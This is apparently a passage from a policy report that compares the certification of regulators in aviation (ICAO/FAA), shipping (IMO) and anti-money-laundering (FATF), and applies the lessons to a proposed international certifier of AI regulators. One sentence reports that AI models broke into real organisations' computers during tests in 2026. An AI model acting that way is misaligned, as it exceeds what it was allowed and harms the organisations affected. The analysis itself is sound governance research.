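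Since 2006 the European Commission, advised by a committee of national experts, has published a list of airlines that it bans from EU airspace. It can ban a single airline or every airline that a particular state oversees, and it can make exceptions. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, readmitted the national carrier, Garuda, and three others in 2009, and lifted the last of the bans in 2018. Making exceptions is fairer to a careful airline with a weak regulator, but it requires the EU to examine airlines individually, which jurisdictional certification is supposed to make unnecessary.

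Other states use ICAO's standards in narrower ways. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they were issued under requirements that meet ICAO's minimum. Governments can also act without waiting for an audit. In 2015 the United Kingdom stopped all flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh in Egypt after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

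In January 2015 ICAO audited Thailand and found serious faults in how its Department of Civil Aviation had certified airlines. ICAO raised a Significant Safety Concern and gave the department 90 days to resolve it.

Other governments acted before the deadline. In March Japan stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, including charters, and South Korea took similar action. NokScoot and Thai AirAsia X, two low-cost airlines expanding in north-east Asia, lost planned flights. Japan was responding to doubts about the department that had certified the airlines, so an airline could lose flights even if it was safe.

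ICAO published the concern on 18 June 2015. In October Thailand replaced the department with a new Civil Aviation Authority. The FAA nevertheless downgraded Thailand to Category 2 on 1 December. No Thai flights to the United States had to stop, because Thai Airways had ended its last US route, to Los Angeles, a few weeks earlier, but no Thai airline could start a new US route. The same month, the EU considered Thailand's case and decided against a ban.

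The new authority then had to re-examine the airlines its predecessor had approved for international flights. In September 2017 it suspended the international services of about a dozen that had not passed in time. ICAO withdrew its concern the following month. The FAA did not restore Thailand to Category 1 until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade and seven and a half years after ICAO's decision.

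Three major markets thus treated the same regulator in three ways. Japan acted before ICAO had published anything, the EU never imposed a ban, and the United States kept its restriction long after ICAO had lifted its own warning. The FAA and ICAO were judging slightly different things, since ICAO had closed one grave concern while the FAA wanted the Thai regulator to meet its standard as a whole. Even so, a Thai official in 2018 could not have learned from ICAO's conclusions alone what else would satisfy foreign governments. Under the strong form of the IAIO design, in which members must restrict trade with uncertified states, the restrictions would depend only on whether a state held a certificate. This would be more predictable for a state in Thailand's position, but a mistaken finding would do much more harm, because no member could decide, as the EU did, that a ban was unnecessary.

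The case is good evidence that an audit finding can change a regulator. Within three years of the audit, Thailand had created a new authority and suspended airlines that the old one had allowed to fly. The case is weaker evidence about what caused these changes, because the published warning, the lost flights and the threat of an EU ban all came within one year.

### Mexico, 2021 to 2023

Thailand had no flights to the United States to lose, but Mexico had many. Between October 2020 and February 2021, the FAA reassessed Mexico's Federal Civil Aviation Agency and found that it fell short of ICAO's standards in several areas. The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 on 25 May 2021.

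Mexican airlines kept their existing US services but could not open new routes, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Delta Air Lines could no longer sell seats under its own code on its partner Aeroméxico's flights. US airlines could still add flights to Mexico.

The FAA sent experts to help the Mexican agency, and in 2023 Mexico's Congress amended the country's aviation law. The FAA restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023, nearly 28 months after the downgrade. After an earlier downgrade in 2010, it had restored the rating in about four months.

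So Mexico, a large state, changed its law under this kind of pressure, but it was unusually exposed because the United States is by far its most important foreign aviation market. A country whose AI companies sold mostly at home, or to other uncertified states, would have less reason to comply. The second downgrade suggests that a regulator can recover its rating without securing the staff and money to keep it.

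US airlines gained an advantage over their Mexican competitors while the restriction lasted, although Delta lost business too. A foreign government might therefore suspect the FAA of acting for commercial reasons, even if it did not. This is an argument for an international certifier, which would have no national airline or AI company to protect. But because the FAA acts independently, it could downgrade Mexico without first winning a vote among governments that feared they might be next. Resistance from such governments has been more of a problem for the IMO.

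### Shipping audits

Every merchant ship is registered in a country, its flag state, which is responsible for the ship's safety and its crew's qualifications. Many owners choose a flag state they have no other connection to. Countries whose ports the ship visits can also inspect it and, if necessary, detain it.

The IMO audits states on how well they carry out their duties under its conventions. The audits were voluntary until they became mandatory in January 2016, according to IMO's *IMSAS Continuous Monitoring Mechanism (ICMM) Booklet*. The first mandatory round covered 168 member states, or 94 per cent of the membership by IMO's count, and took about a decade. As in aviation, the auditors examine governments, and the states draw up corrective action plans.

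The IMO has no enforcement powers of its own. Trager and colleagues describe it as a clearing house for information about compliance, which states use to decide how to treat other countries' ships. Ports may turn away or detain ships from a country that doesn't comply. Foreign ships that call at a non-compliant state's ports may also face costly inspections and delays elsewhere.

The audits also reveal weaknesses in the IMO's own rules. The organisation combines lessons from groups of audits into summary reports for its technical committees. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that, after an earlier analysis of these summaries, the committee agreed to put an amendment to the rules on search and rescue plans for passenger ships on its future agenda. But the process is slow. At the same meeting, in May 2026, the committee referred the lessons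 from 11 audits for study, some completed as early as 2022.

The IMO adopted a revised framework for the audits in December 2025, and the next round starts in July 2027. Under the new framework, the IMO will choose which states to audit based on risk and monitor them between audits, according to Shipping Australia (2026). ICAO similarly moved to continuous monitoring in 2013. Both agencies seem to have concluded that periodic audits alone give them too little information.

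### The white list

A different IMO procedure comes closer to jurisdictional certification. The International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW), agreed in 1978, sets minimum qualifications for ships' officers and crews. At first, governments applied it with little outside scrutiny. Since amendments made in 1995, they must send the IMO detailed information about how they apply the convention. The IMO reviews this information and publishes a list of the countries it has confirmed as compliant, known in the shipping industry as the white list. The IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code* describes this process.

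A country applies by submitting information about its laws, training, certification of seafarers and quality checks. Experts nominated by governments, called "competent persons", review the submission. The Maritime Safety Committee, on which all IMO members may sit, then decides whether the country gives "full and complete effect" to the convention. Listed countries must later submit reports of independent evaluations to show that they still do.

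Unlike an ICAO score, this is a formal yes-or-no judgment of the state. But the procedure cannot establish "full and complete effect". A British minister told Parliament in 2001 that countries had qualified "through submission of specified documents" (Hansard, 2001). Reviewers who read a country's account of its maritime colleges may not discover that a college has sold certificates to officers.

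The legal effect is also weaker than the name suggests. MarineLink's *71 Countries Make IMO's Initial STCW White List* explained that certificates from an unlisted country remained valid and that nothing in the convention barred their holders from working, though a listed flag state could choose to refuse them. Listing does not guarantee acceptance either. The British minister called listing only a starting point, because each state must satisfy itself that another's training is adequate. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore (2026) still evaluates foreign authorities itself and signs an undertaking with each one before recognising its certificates.

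The list grew from 71 countries to 130. Countries were supposed to keep reporting evidence that they complied, but the IMO had never enforced this requirement. In 2019 it examined what would happen if it did, and found that 76 of the 130 would come off the list. The Nautilus Federation, a group of seafarers' unions, reported that those at risk included Panama and the Bahamas, two of the world's largest flag states, along with the United Kingdom, Norway and the Netherlands.

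The IMO therefore lacked current evidence for more than half of the countries on its list, although a place on the list was supposed to depend on that evidence. The 76 countries had not necessarily trained their sailors badly. They had failed to meet reporting rules, and the IMO had started its review because governments complained that the competent persons took too long to assess reports. Norway, for example, probably had good maritime colleges, but its file was incomplete.

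The IMO's attempt to correct this went badly. In February 2019, according to Fin24 (2019), it circulated its intention to remove non-compliant countries from its white list, listing as many as 87 that might be affected. South Africa was one of them, and people there who were worried about seafarers' jobs heavily criticized the country's maritime authority. Tilayi, an official at the authority, later said that 80 countries had been very upset and called the circular "a diplomatic boo-boo". The IMO put off any removals for two years, as Engineering News' *South African seafarers given reprieve after 'white list' jobs scare* reported.

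The threat failed because it applied to so many countries at once. ICAO could single out Thailand, and other governments could restrict Thai airlines with little harm to themselves. But if the IMO had removed Panama, the Bahamas and the United Kingdom together, it would have cast doubt on the crews of thousands of ships that world trade needed. The countries at risk also sat on the committee that would have had to remove them. After years without enforcement, each country could point to dozens of others in the same position.

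An AI certifier could reach the same point if it let small failures pass in its early years. To prevent this, certificates could expire unless the state submits fresh evidence and the certifier approves it. A certificate would then end if nobody acted. But the certifier would have to work quickly, or states would lose their markets because of its backlog.

The white list is still in use. In May 2026 the committee added San Marino and confirmed that 13 countries continued to comply, among them the Bahamas and the United Kingdom, which had both been at risk in 2019. It also reconfirmed North Korea. This may mean that the committee judges seafarer training without regard to politics, or that well-prepared documents are enough to pass. Outsiders can't tell which, because the published decision covers all 13 countries in a single paragraph. The committee rejected none of the reports it considered,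 although weak ones may never reach it.

### Do the audits reduce accidents?

In support of their proposal, Trager and colleagues point out that under ICAO, civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded it, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Flying certainly became far safer, but these figures provide very little evidence about the effect of audits. ICAO did not start its universal audit programme, which the IAIO would imitate, until 1999, 55 years into that 75-year period.

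The comparison also cannot separate the effects of ICAO's other work from those of everything else that changed. Since 1944 airlines have gained jet engines, weather radar, flight simulators and systems that warn pilots of high ground. Some of these spread partly because ICAO set standards for them, but many would have spread anyway because airlines have their own reasons to prevent crashes. No group of similar countries stayed outside ICAO to serve as a control.

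A comparison of two single years can also show either progress or decline, depending on the years and the measure chosen. The figure of 23 must cover only the more serious accidents, since ICAO (2025) counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024 and described its recent figures as lower than before the pandemic. There were 66 accidents in 2023, 95 in 2024 and 85 in 2025. Deaths rose throughout, from 72 to 296 to 387, even though fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, because a single crash in 2025 killed 260 people.

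ICAO offers a better comparison in its audit report. It takes the lowest annual rate of fatal accidents from 1975 to 1999, applies it to the growing traffic of later years, and finds that far fewer fatal accidents happened than this predicts. The comparison allows for the growth in flying and starts from the right date, but it assumes that the rate would never have fallen below that low without audits. Suppose that better aircraft and training alone cut the rate by 5 per cent a year. After 25 years it would be 0.95²⁵, or 28 per cent, of its starting level. For that year, ICAO's method would predict about 3.6 times as many accidents as happened, even if the audits had achieved nothing. ICAO itself credits the improvement to the audits, technology and other safety measures together.

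Comparing countries addresses the question more directly. An ICAO report from about 2011 found that states' audit scores correlated with their accident rates, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Good oversight may explain this by preventing crashes, but wealth may also explain it, because richer countries can afford well-staffed regulators as well as newer aircraft and better-equipped airports. A link between oversight and safety also would not by itself show that audits improve oversight.

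ICAO audited countries in different years, so a researcher could run a stronger test by checking whether accident rates fell soon after each country's audit, compared with similar countries still waiting for theirs. But fatal accidents are now extremely rare. There were four in 38 million flights in 2025, so nearly every country had none, including those with poor regulators. The researcher would have to use minor accidents or the faults that inspectors find on aircraft, and poorly supervised airlines may be the least likely to report them.

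The effect is even harder to test in shipping. The IMO's mandatory audits are only a decade old, and the white list doesn't allow a good comparison between countries that kept their place and countries that lost it, because as of 2019 the IMO had not enforced its rule for removing countries.

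## Money laundering: rules on paper and results in practice

ICAO's audits and the IMO's white list mostly test whether a state has the right laws and follows the right procedures. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, also gives countries a separate grade for how well their laws work. It publishes two lists of countries with weak controls, and researchers have tried to measure what happens to the listed countries.

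*FATF February 2026 Plenary* (Ibekaku-Nwagwu, 2026) dates the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to a G7 summit in Paris in July 1989. No treaty makes its standards binding. Its members are 38 countries and territories, one of them suspended, plus the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards elsewhere, and the network covers more than 200 jurisdictions. Most of the states subject to FATF's judgements therefore have no seat of their own.

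### Two sets of grades

FATF's 40 Recommendations require a country, among other things, to make money laundering a crime, ensure that banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and set up a unit to analyse the reports. FATF grades the country's technical compliance with each Recommendation.

It then grades effectiveness against 11 "immediate outcomes", results a working system should produce. For example, courts should convict and punish money launderers, and criminals should lose their profits and be unable to hide behind anonymous companies.

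Suppose Estmark requires its banks to report suspicious payments and has given a police unit the power to investigate them. It would get a good technical grade for reporting. But if the unit has three staff and 40,000 unread reports, and none of its cases has reached court, Estmark would get poor grades on the outcomes for financial intelligence and prosecution.

Both scales have four steps, which FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) sets out beside the American grades.

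| Technical compliance (40 Recommendations) | Effectiveness (11 outcomes) |
|---|---|
| Compliant: no shortcomings | High: minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant: minor shortcomings | Substantial: moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant: moderate shortcomings | Moderate: major improvements needed |
| Non-compliant: major shortcomings | Low: fundamental improvements needed |

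Assessors grade technical compliance and effectiveness differently, although the two scales look alike. For technical compliance, they compare a country's law with a list of criteria, and two competent lawyers would usually agree. For effectiveness, they look at statistics and past cases, interview prosecutors and bankers, and decide how much to expect of a country with that level of risk. Ten convictions a year might be plenty for Iceland but far too few for the United Kingdom. FATF sets no quota, so the grade rests on the assessors' judgement, which a country can dispute if it dislikes the result.

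### Peers and the plenary

The assessors are officials from other governments, such as prosecutors, police officers and bank supervisors, and FATF's staff support them. Other organisations sometimes lead the assessment, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) did for Austria. The team reviews the country's laws mostly from documents and spends most of its visit examining effectiveness. In the latest evaluation of the United States, the visit ran from 9 to 27 March 2026.

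The team's report then goes to the plenary, where FATF's members meet three times a year. The plenary adopted the American report in October, and FATF published it on 1 December. Ibekaku-Nwagwu notes that the plenary decides by consensus and can overrule the assessors' findings.

Governments therefore decide one another's final grades. Each member knows that it will be graded too, which is a reason to go easy on the others. A member may also want a rival marked down. Publishing the full report limits both temptations because outsiders can compare the evidence with the grade, though they don't see the bargaining.

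### From poor grades to the lists

In the fourth round of evaluations, whose reports began to appear in 2014, a country qualified for closer review if its grades fell below any of four thresholds:

- partially compliant or non-compliant on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations;
- partially compliant or non-compliant on at least three of six especially important ones, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions on terrorists, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious payments;
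- Low on at least six of the 11 outcomes;
- Low or Moderate on at least nine outcomes, with at least two of them Low.

FATF could also review a country that refused to be evaluated, or one a member nominated because of a particular danger. The country normally had a year to improve. FATF gave priority to countries whose financial sectors held more than $5 billion, so some very small economies avoided review.

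If the country did not improve enough, the plenary could place it under "increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list. In FATF's terms, a grey-listed country has committed to fix its deficiencies by agreed dates. It leaves the list when it has completed its action plan and a visit has confirmed the results. Countries with more serious deficiencies go on the black list, and FATF asks other governments to act in response.

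The fifth round gives more weight to results. Latvia was the first country in the wider network to go through it in June 2025, according to FIU Latvia's *Latvia's AML/CFT system internationally recognised as overall effective*. FATF (2025) announced that October that Belgium and Malaysia were the first FATF members to do so, and their reports came out in December. Each evaluated country now receives a "roadmap" of the most important actions and has three years to complete them. The rounds are also meant to be shorter.

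FATF also changed what some of the outcomes cover. In the fourth round, a single outcome covered the supervision of both banks and non-financial businesses, such as lawyers and estate agents. The non-financial businesses now have a separate outcome, so a country can no longer offset a failure to supervise them by supervising its banks well.

In October 2024 FATF also changed its rules on which countries get listed. It decided to concentrate on its own members, high-income countries, and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion. It will normally leave out countries that the United Nations classes as least developed, unless the plenary finds that one poses a significant risk. That country then gets two years to improve before a listing, rather than one.

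### The lists in December 2026

The grey list had 22 jurisdictions in June 2026, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco on 30 October, according to a US Treasury notice reported in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The remaining 18 are Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

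Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remain on the black list. FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

The grey list has much less official force than the black list. FATF does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries, though the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms to consider the listing when they assess risk. The United Kingdom used to require extra checks for countries on either list. Since 30 June 2026 it has required them automatically only for the black list, as HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains. British firms must still make these checks wherever they judge the risk to be high, and they may well judge it to be high for a grey-listed country.

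### What a listing costs

The evidence suggests that being on the grey list harms a country beyond the embarrassment, even though governments do so little about the list. The size of the harm is uncertain.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper on 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when FATF grey-listed a country. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, such as unstable politics, so Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose which variables, from a large set, to hold constant.

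The effect is very large, but the exact figure may not be reliable. When Kida and Paetzold estimated the parts separately, they found falls of 3.0 per cent of GDP for direct investment, 2.9 per cent for shares and bonds, and 3.6 per cent for bank loans and other flows. These add up to 9.5 per cent, so at least some of the estimates must be rough. The method also cannot control for factors that nobody has measured. For example, if a government's corruption becomes obvious, investors may leave and FATF may list the country at about the same time, without one causing the other.

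*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found a milder effect, using records from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. The paper found only limited evidence of an effect on trade. A country can lose investment without losing many payments, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Together they make it likely that listing does some damage, but they do not show whether the damage is usually severe.

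### Whether listed states reform

The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that banks do most of the enforcing. When FATF lists a country, foreign banks see a higher risk of trouble with their own regulators and cut back their lending. Banks in the listed country then lobby their government for new laws. Morse finds that listing significantly increased the number of countries whose laws on terrorist financing met FATF's standards.

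Her account explains how FATF, which has no treaty and no power to fine anyone, can change the law in states that never joined it. But banks react to its lists because they already face large fines for handling criminal money. A certifier in a field without such fines could publish the same kind of list and have no effect. Partly for this reason, the IAIO proposal would have states write the consequences into law.

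Countries also tend to get off the grey list. FATF grey-listed 22 of Africa's 54 states during the fourth round, by Ibekaku-Nwagwu's count, and they spent an average of about three years on the list. Fourteen had left by February 2026. Algeria and Namibia followed in June, and Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in October, so only Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan remain. To leave, a country has to show FATF some results as well as new laws. But FATF decides when the results are good enough, so removal from the list is weak evidence of lasting change.

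### Laws for show

A government that wants to get off a list, or avoid being put on one, will start with the easiest step, which is usually passing a law. Training investigators takes longer, and a minister may never be willing to let a relative be prosecuted.

FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its Recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. It is a considerable achievement that most of the world wrote similar rules into very different legal systems within about a decade. FATF may not have caused all of this, since the United States, the IMF and the banks were pressing for the same rules. The two figures also come from different tests, because FATF revised its standards and its method in between.

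Most importantly, the figures measure technical compliance. The same FATF report found that 52 per cent of countries had the laws they needed to establish who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent did so effectively. Similarly, ICAO's audits show states improving their legislation faster than their inspections.

For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms followed international standards that required them to ask clients for proof of identity. They posed as clients who wanted to set up an untraceable company and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper documents, and in 22 per cent they asked for none at all. Firms in places known as tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and the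 United Kingdom.

The experiment covered only one kind of business, and it stopped at an email exchange, so some firms might have asked for a passport before completing a sale. But it revealed something that reading the statutes would have missed, and it cost very little compared with a mutual evaluation.

Laws passed for show can still be useful. Prosecutors need a law before they can bring a case, and a later government or the courts may take seriously a law that was passed to please foreigners. FATF has kept grading countries' laws while giving more weight to results. The published grades now show the gap between the two, so a country can no longer rely on its legislation alone.

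### The United States, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 FATF rated the United States non-compliant on Recommendation 24, which covers the ownership of companies, and Low on the matching outcome. People could set up an American company without telling any government who owned or controlled it.

Congress then passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their "beneficial owners", the people who really own or control them. Reporting began on 1 January 2024. That year FATF raised the American grade by two steps, to largely compliant (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist*, 2024). JD Supra attributes the upgrade partly to the new law.

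In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement, after they had filed about 15 million reports. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and plans to delete the information it holds on American owners. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) quotes the new FATF report, in which the assessors estimate that the rule now covers 11,667 foreign companies a year, whereas the original was to cover 32 million companies. The assessors lowered the US rating on Recommendation 24 to partially compliant and again rated the outcome Low.

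The technical grade rose two steps for a law that had only just begun to operate, and it stayed there for a year and a half after the Treasury exempted nearly every company. The effectiveness grade was the same at both ends of the decade and is a better guide to what a money launderer would have faced. But FATF does not normally revise effectiveness grades between evaluations, so any improvement in American enforcement in 2024 would not appear in them.

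The case also shows why the overall rise from 36 to 76 per cent may slightly overstate governments' progress. Countries have good reason to request a better grade as soon as they pass a law, but if they severely weaken one, they can stay silent until the assessors return.

### Whether the powerful get the same treatment

Before the American report appeared, the headline of *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER*, in the trade journal Money Laundering Bulletin, raised the question of whether FATF would ever grey-list the United States. FATF has not done so. It found the American system "mature and highly capable" and rated nine of the 11 outcomes High or Substantial. The second Low rating was for the supervision of lawyers, accountants, estate agents and others outside finance. The country is now in "enhanced follow-up", which means it reports to FATF more often but is not listed.

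FATF's rules support this result. The United States' two Low grades are well short of the six that would have qualified a country for review in the fourth round, and its grades on the other nine outcomes don't meet the mixed threshold either. The assessors also wrote bluntly that the United States had narrowed its reporting rule "without a clear-risk based justification", which suggests that FATF was not simply afraid of Washington.

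Any unfairness lies in the thresholds, which count outcomes regardless of how much a failure matters to the rest of the world. Anonymous companies in the world's largest economy can hide far more money than anonymous companies in Papua New Guinea, but each country gets one Low rating. A list based on harm to others might look different from the present one, which includes no FATF members. FATF has grey-listed members before, including Türkiye from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025, but neither is among the most powerful.

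A better test will come by about 2029, when the American roadmap ends. FATF has asked the United States to end the exemption that the Treasury has just made permanent. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) report in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that FATF warned Vietnam in October 2026 about its slow reform. If the United States ignores its roadmap without consequence, other states will conclude that FATF is more lenient with powerful countries.

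FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but still lists Russia among its member countries (FATF, 2026). It confirmed in June 2026 that the suspension stands (FATF, 2026). Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia as well, but FATF has not done so.

Keeping Russia off FATF's lists can be defended on principle. FATF suspended Russia for its conduct in the war, while the lists are for countries with weak financial controls, and Russia's 2019 evaluation was fairly favourable. Listing Russia because of the war would turn a judgement about regulation into an ordinary sanction. But FATF can also list a country because of a specific danger, and Ukraine points to Russia's dealings with Iran and North Korea, both on the black list. The plenary works by consensus, so it would find it very hard to list Russia while several large members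 remain on good terms with it. Under FATF's method, outsiders cannot tell whether Russia has stayed off the list on principle or because members would not agree to list it.

Pakistan's case suggests that politics can also keep a country on the grey list. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 actions in its plan, but FATF kept it on the list and gave it further actions. The next month India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that Pakistan had stayed on the list because of India's efforts. FATF may have had good technical reasons for its decision, but a rival's claim of credit makes them harder to believe. Pakistan stayed on the list until October 2022.

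Poor states have a different complaint. Ibekaku-Nwagwu argues that the weaknesses FATF finds in Africa often come from a lack of money and trained people rather than unwillingness, and that FATF should first work out why a country is failing and help it. If Kida and Paetzold are roughly right, listing such a country takes away capital it needs to improve. The new rules for the least developed countries partly address this complaint. But launderers can use a poor country that nobody is watching, and officials there who want reform can no longer cite the threat of a listing to argue for a bigger budget.

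### Has money laundering fallen?

Nobody knows whether the Financial Action Task Force's 40 Recommendations have reduced money laundering, because there are no reliable year-to-year figures. Launderers do not report their business, so estimates of its size are little more than informed guesses. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put it at about $1.6 trillion for 2009, or 2.7 per cent of world output, and thought that governments seized well under 1 per cent of the total.

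FATF's outcomes do not show whether money laundering has fallen. Convictions and confiscations measure what the authorities do, and a rise in convictions may mean that the police have improved or that there is more crime to catch. Ronald Pol's *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020) argues that the system takes less than 0.1 per cent of criminal money and costs banks and other firms more than a hundred times what it recovers. Those figures depend on the same uncertain estimates, and they leave out crimes that the system deterred by making the profits too hard to use. Pol's main point still holds, because a country can earn good effectiveness grades while criminals keep nearly all their money.

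Smaller tests are possible even without a total. A researcher could resend the emails from *Global Shell Games* every few years in the same countries and check whether firms became stricter after their country was listed. This would measure one obstacle that launderers actually face, and neither the government under review nor its allies in the plenary would help set the score.

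## What an AI regulator would have to show, and what an auditor could miss

Nobody has yet written the standard that a certifier of AI regulators would apply. Trager and colleagues sketched the licences a regulator might issue, but said much less about how an auditor would tell a good regulator from a poor one. Work from 2026 supplies many of the missing parts. One group of researchers mapped the law in 20 jurisdictions, another graded the arrangements of 24 countries, and American policy experts argued about what a federal AI regulator would need. That summer, AI models also broke into real organisations' computers during tests, which gave regulators an early hard case.

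### What a certifier could test

The criteria in this table come from that work and from the aviation and money-laundering audits. None of them is new.

| Criterion | Evidence an auditor could collect | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Laws that let the regulator inspect companies, test models and stop a project | Powers that the regulator never uses |
| Independence | Who pays the regulator, who can dismiss its head, where its staff go next | Informal pressure from ministers or companies |
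| Staff and technical skill | Budgets, vacancies, a sample of the staff's own tests | Competent-looking tests that overlook the real danger |
| Access to unreleased models | The date the regulator first saw each model, and the date the company first used it | Models that a company never declared |
| Incident reporting | The reports on file, and how long companies took to send them | Incidents that nobody reported |
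| Penalties imposed | Fines, suspensions and recalls | Whether a clean record means good companies or inattentive inspectors |
| Results | The share of known faults that the regulator found | Faults that nobody knows about |

Legal powers are the easiest to check, because an auditor can read the statute. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for US legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives a fairly complete list of these powers. The regulator would set minimum standards for companies' safety plans, examine the companies, test their models, receive reports of incidents, and halt a project or recall a model in an emergency. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

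ARI also distinguishes whether a company follows its own safety plan from whether the plan is good enough, and an examiner has to establish both. A regulator that checked only whether companies follow their plans would approve a company that followed a plan that required very little.

A regulator's independence depends partly on who funds it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a proposal to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. Such funding can create a conflict of interest, as it did before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, though critics worry that public members develop their own interests over time. An auditor could trace a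 regulator's income and its board members' careers fairly easily, but would have more trouble detecting informal political pressure, such as a phone call from a minister.

Skill may be harder to obtain than independence. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that people who can test the most advanced models increasingly work in the private sector. It also says that each American company currently decides, release by release, whether to give outside evaluators access to its models under a non-disclosure agreement. Access at release can be too late. ARI points to evidence that a model can become dangerous while only the company's own staff are using it.

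Results would be the best criterion, but they are the hardest to measure. An auditor would want to know what share of dangerous practices a regulator discovers, but nobody has a list of the ones it missed. The auditor could estimate that share by arranging, with a company's consent, for a flawed safety report to reach the regulator and seeing whether anyone notices. *Global Shell Games* used a similar method, with researchers posing as clients. But experts would still disagree about some of the flaws, because there is no settled science of testing frontier models.

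### Two surveys of the rules

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of places that have no frontier AI company of their own, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Kenya and Peru. In June and July 2026, the researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction, and outside experts checked what they found. The resulting collection contains 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. The researchers sorted the provisions in these documents into four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and their monitoring, and the reporting of serious incidents.

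Most governments have covered these subjects without obliging anyone to do much. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are binding law. Of the 136 provisions on testing, six are binding, and only two of those apply to the companies that build models. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment. Most provisions that call for a test don't specify what result would count as a failure. Only two provisions in the sample call for assessing how much a model adds to what a malicious user could already do, and only four call for assessing whether people can reliably control or stop it.

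Eleven of the jurisdictions have an official body that tests models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards, but companies choose which models to submit and the institute cannot order them to change anything. It would probably do well on technical skill and fail on legal powers. A certifier would have to decide whether strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. The "full compliance" rule in the 2023 design presumably would not allow this.

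Incident reporting was the least developed area. Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four parts: who must receive the report, what kind of event triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens to a company that fails to report. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions they found had both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are in EU law and the third is a Brazilian rule for courts. South Korea's general AI law places binding duties on companies but creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only Korean channel is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

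The map would be an incomplete basis for certificates because it records what a regulator may do, but not whether it has the staff, money or skill to do it. It could also be unfair. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan treat a ministry's guidance as an order, so Japan's lack of binding law may matter less than it appears to in the figures. The researchers also took some of their categories from EU law, which they acknowledge helps the EU look complete.

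Even the legal part was harder than it sounds. The paper's summary states that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to test their models, but the chapter on testing lists a South Korean law that does. A results table also shows Taiwan as having testing provisions, while the text says it has none. Such mistakes are easy to make in a working draft that covers 101 documents, but whether a certifier passed South Korea would depend on which reading it used.

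The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the source of the S-to-D tiers, comes closer to measuring practice. It also covers the United States and China, which the mapping left out. For each of 24 countries, the researchers looked in public sources for answers to 130 yes-or-no questions. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier on each indicator, but did not combine the tiers into a national score.

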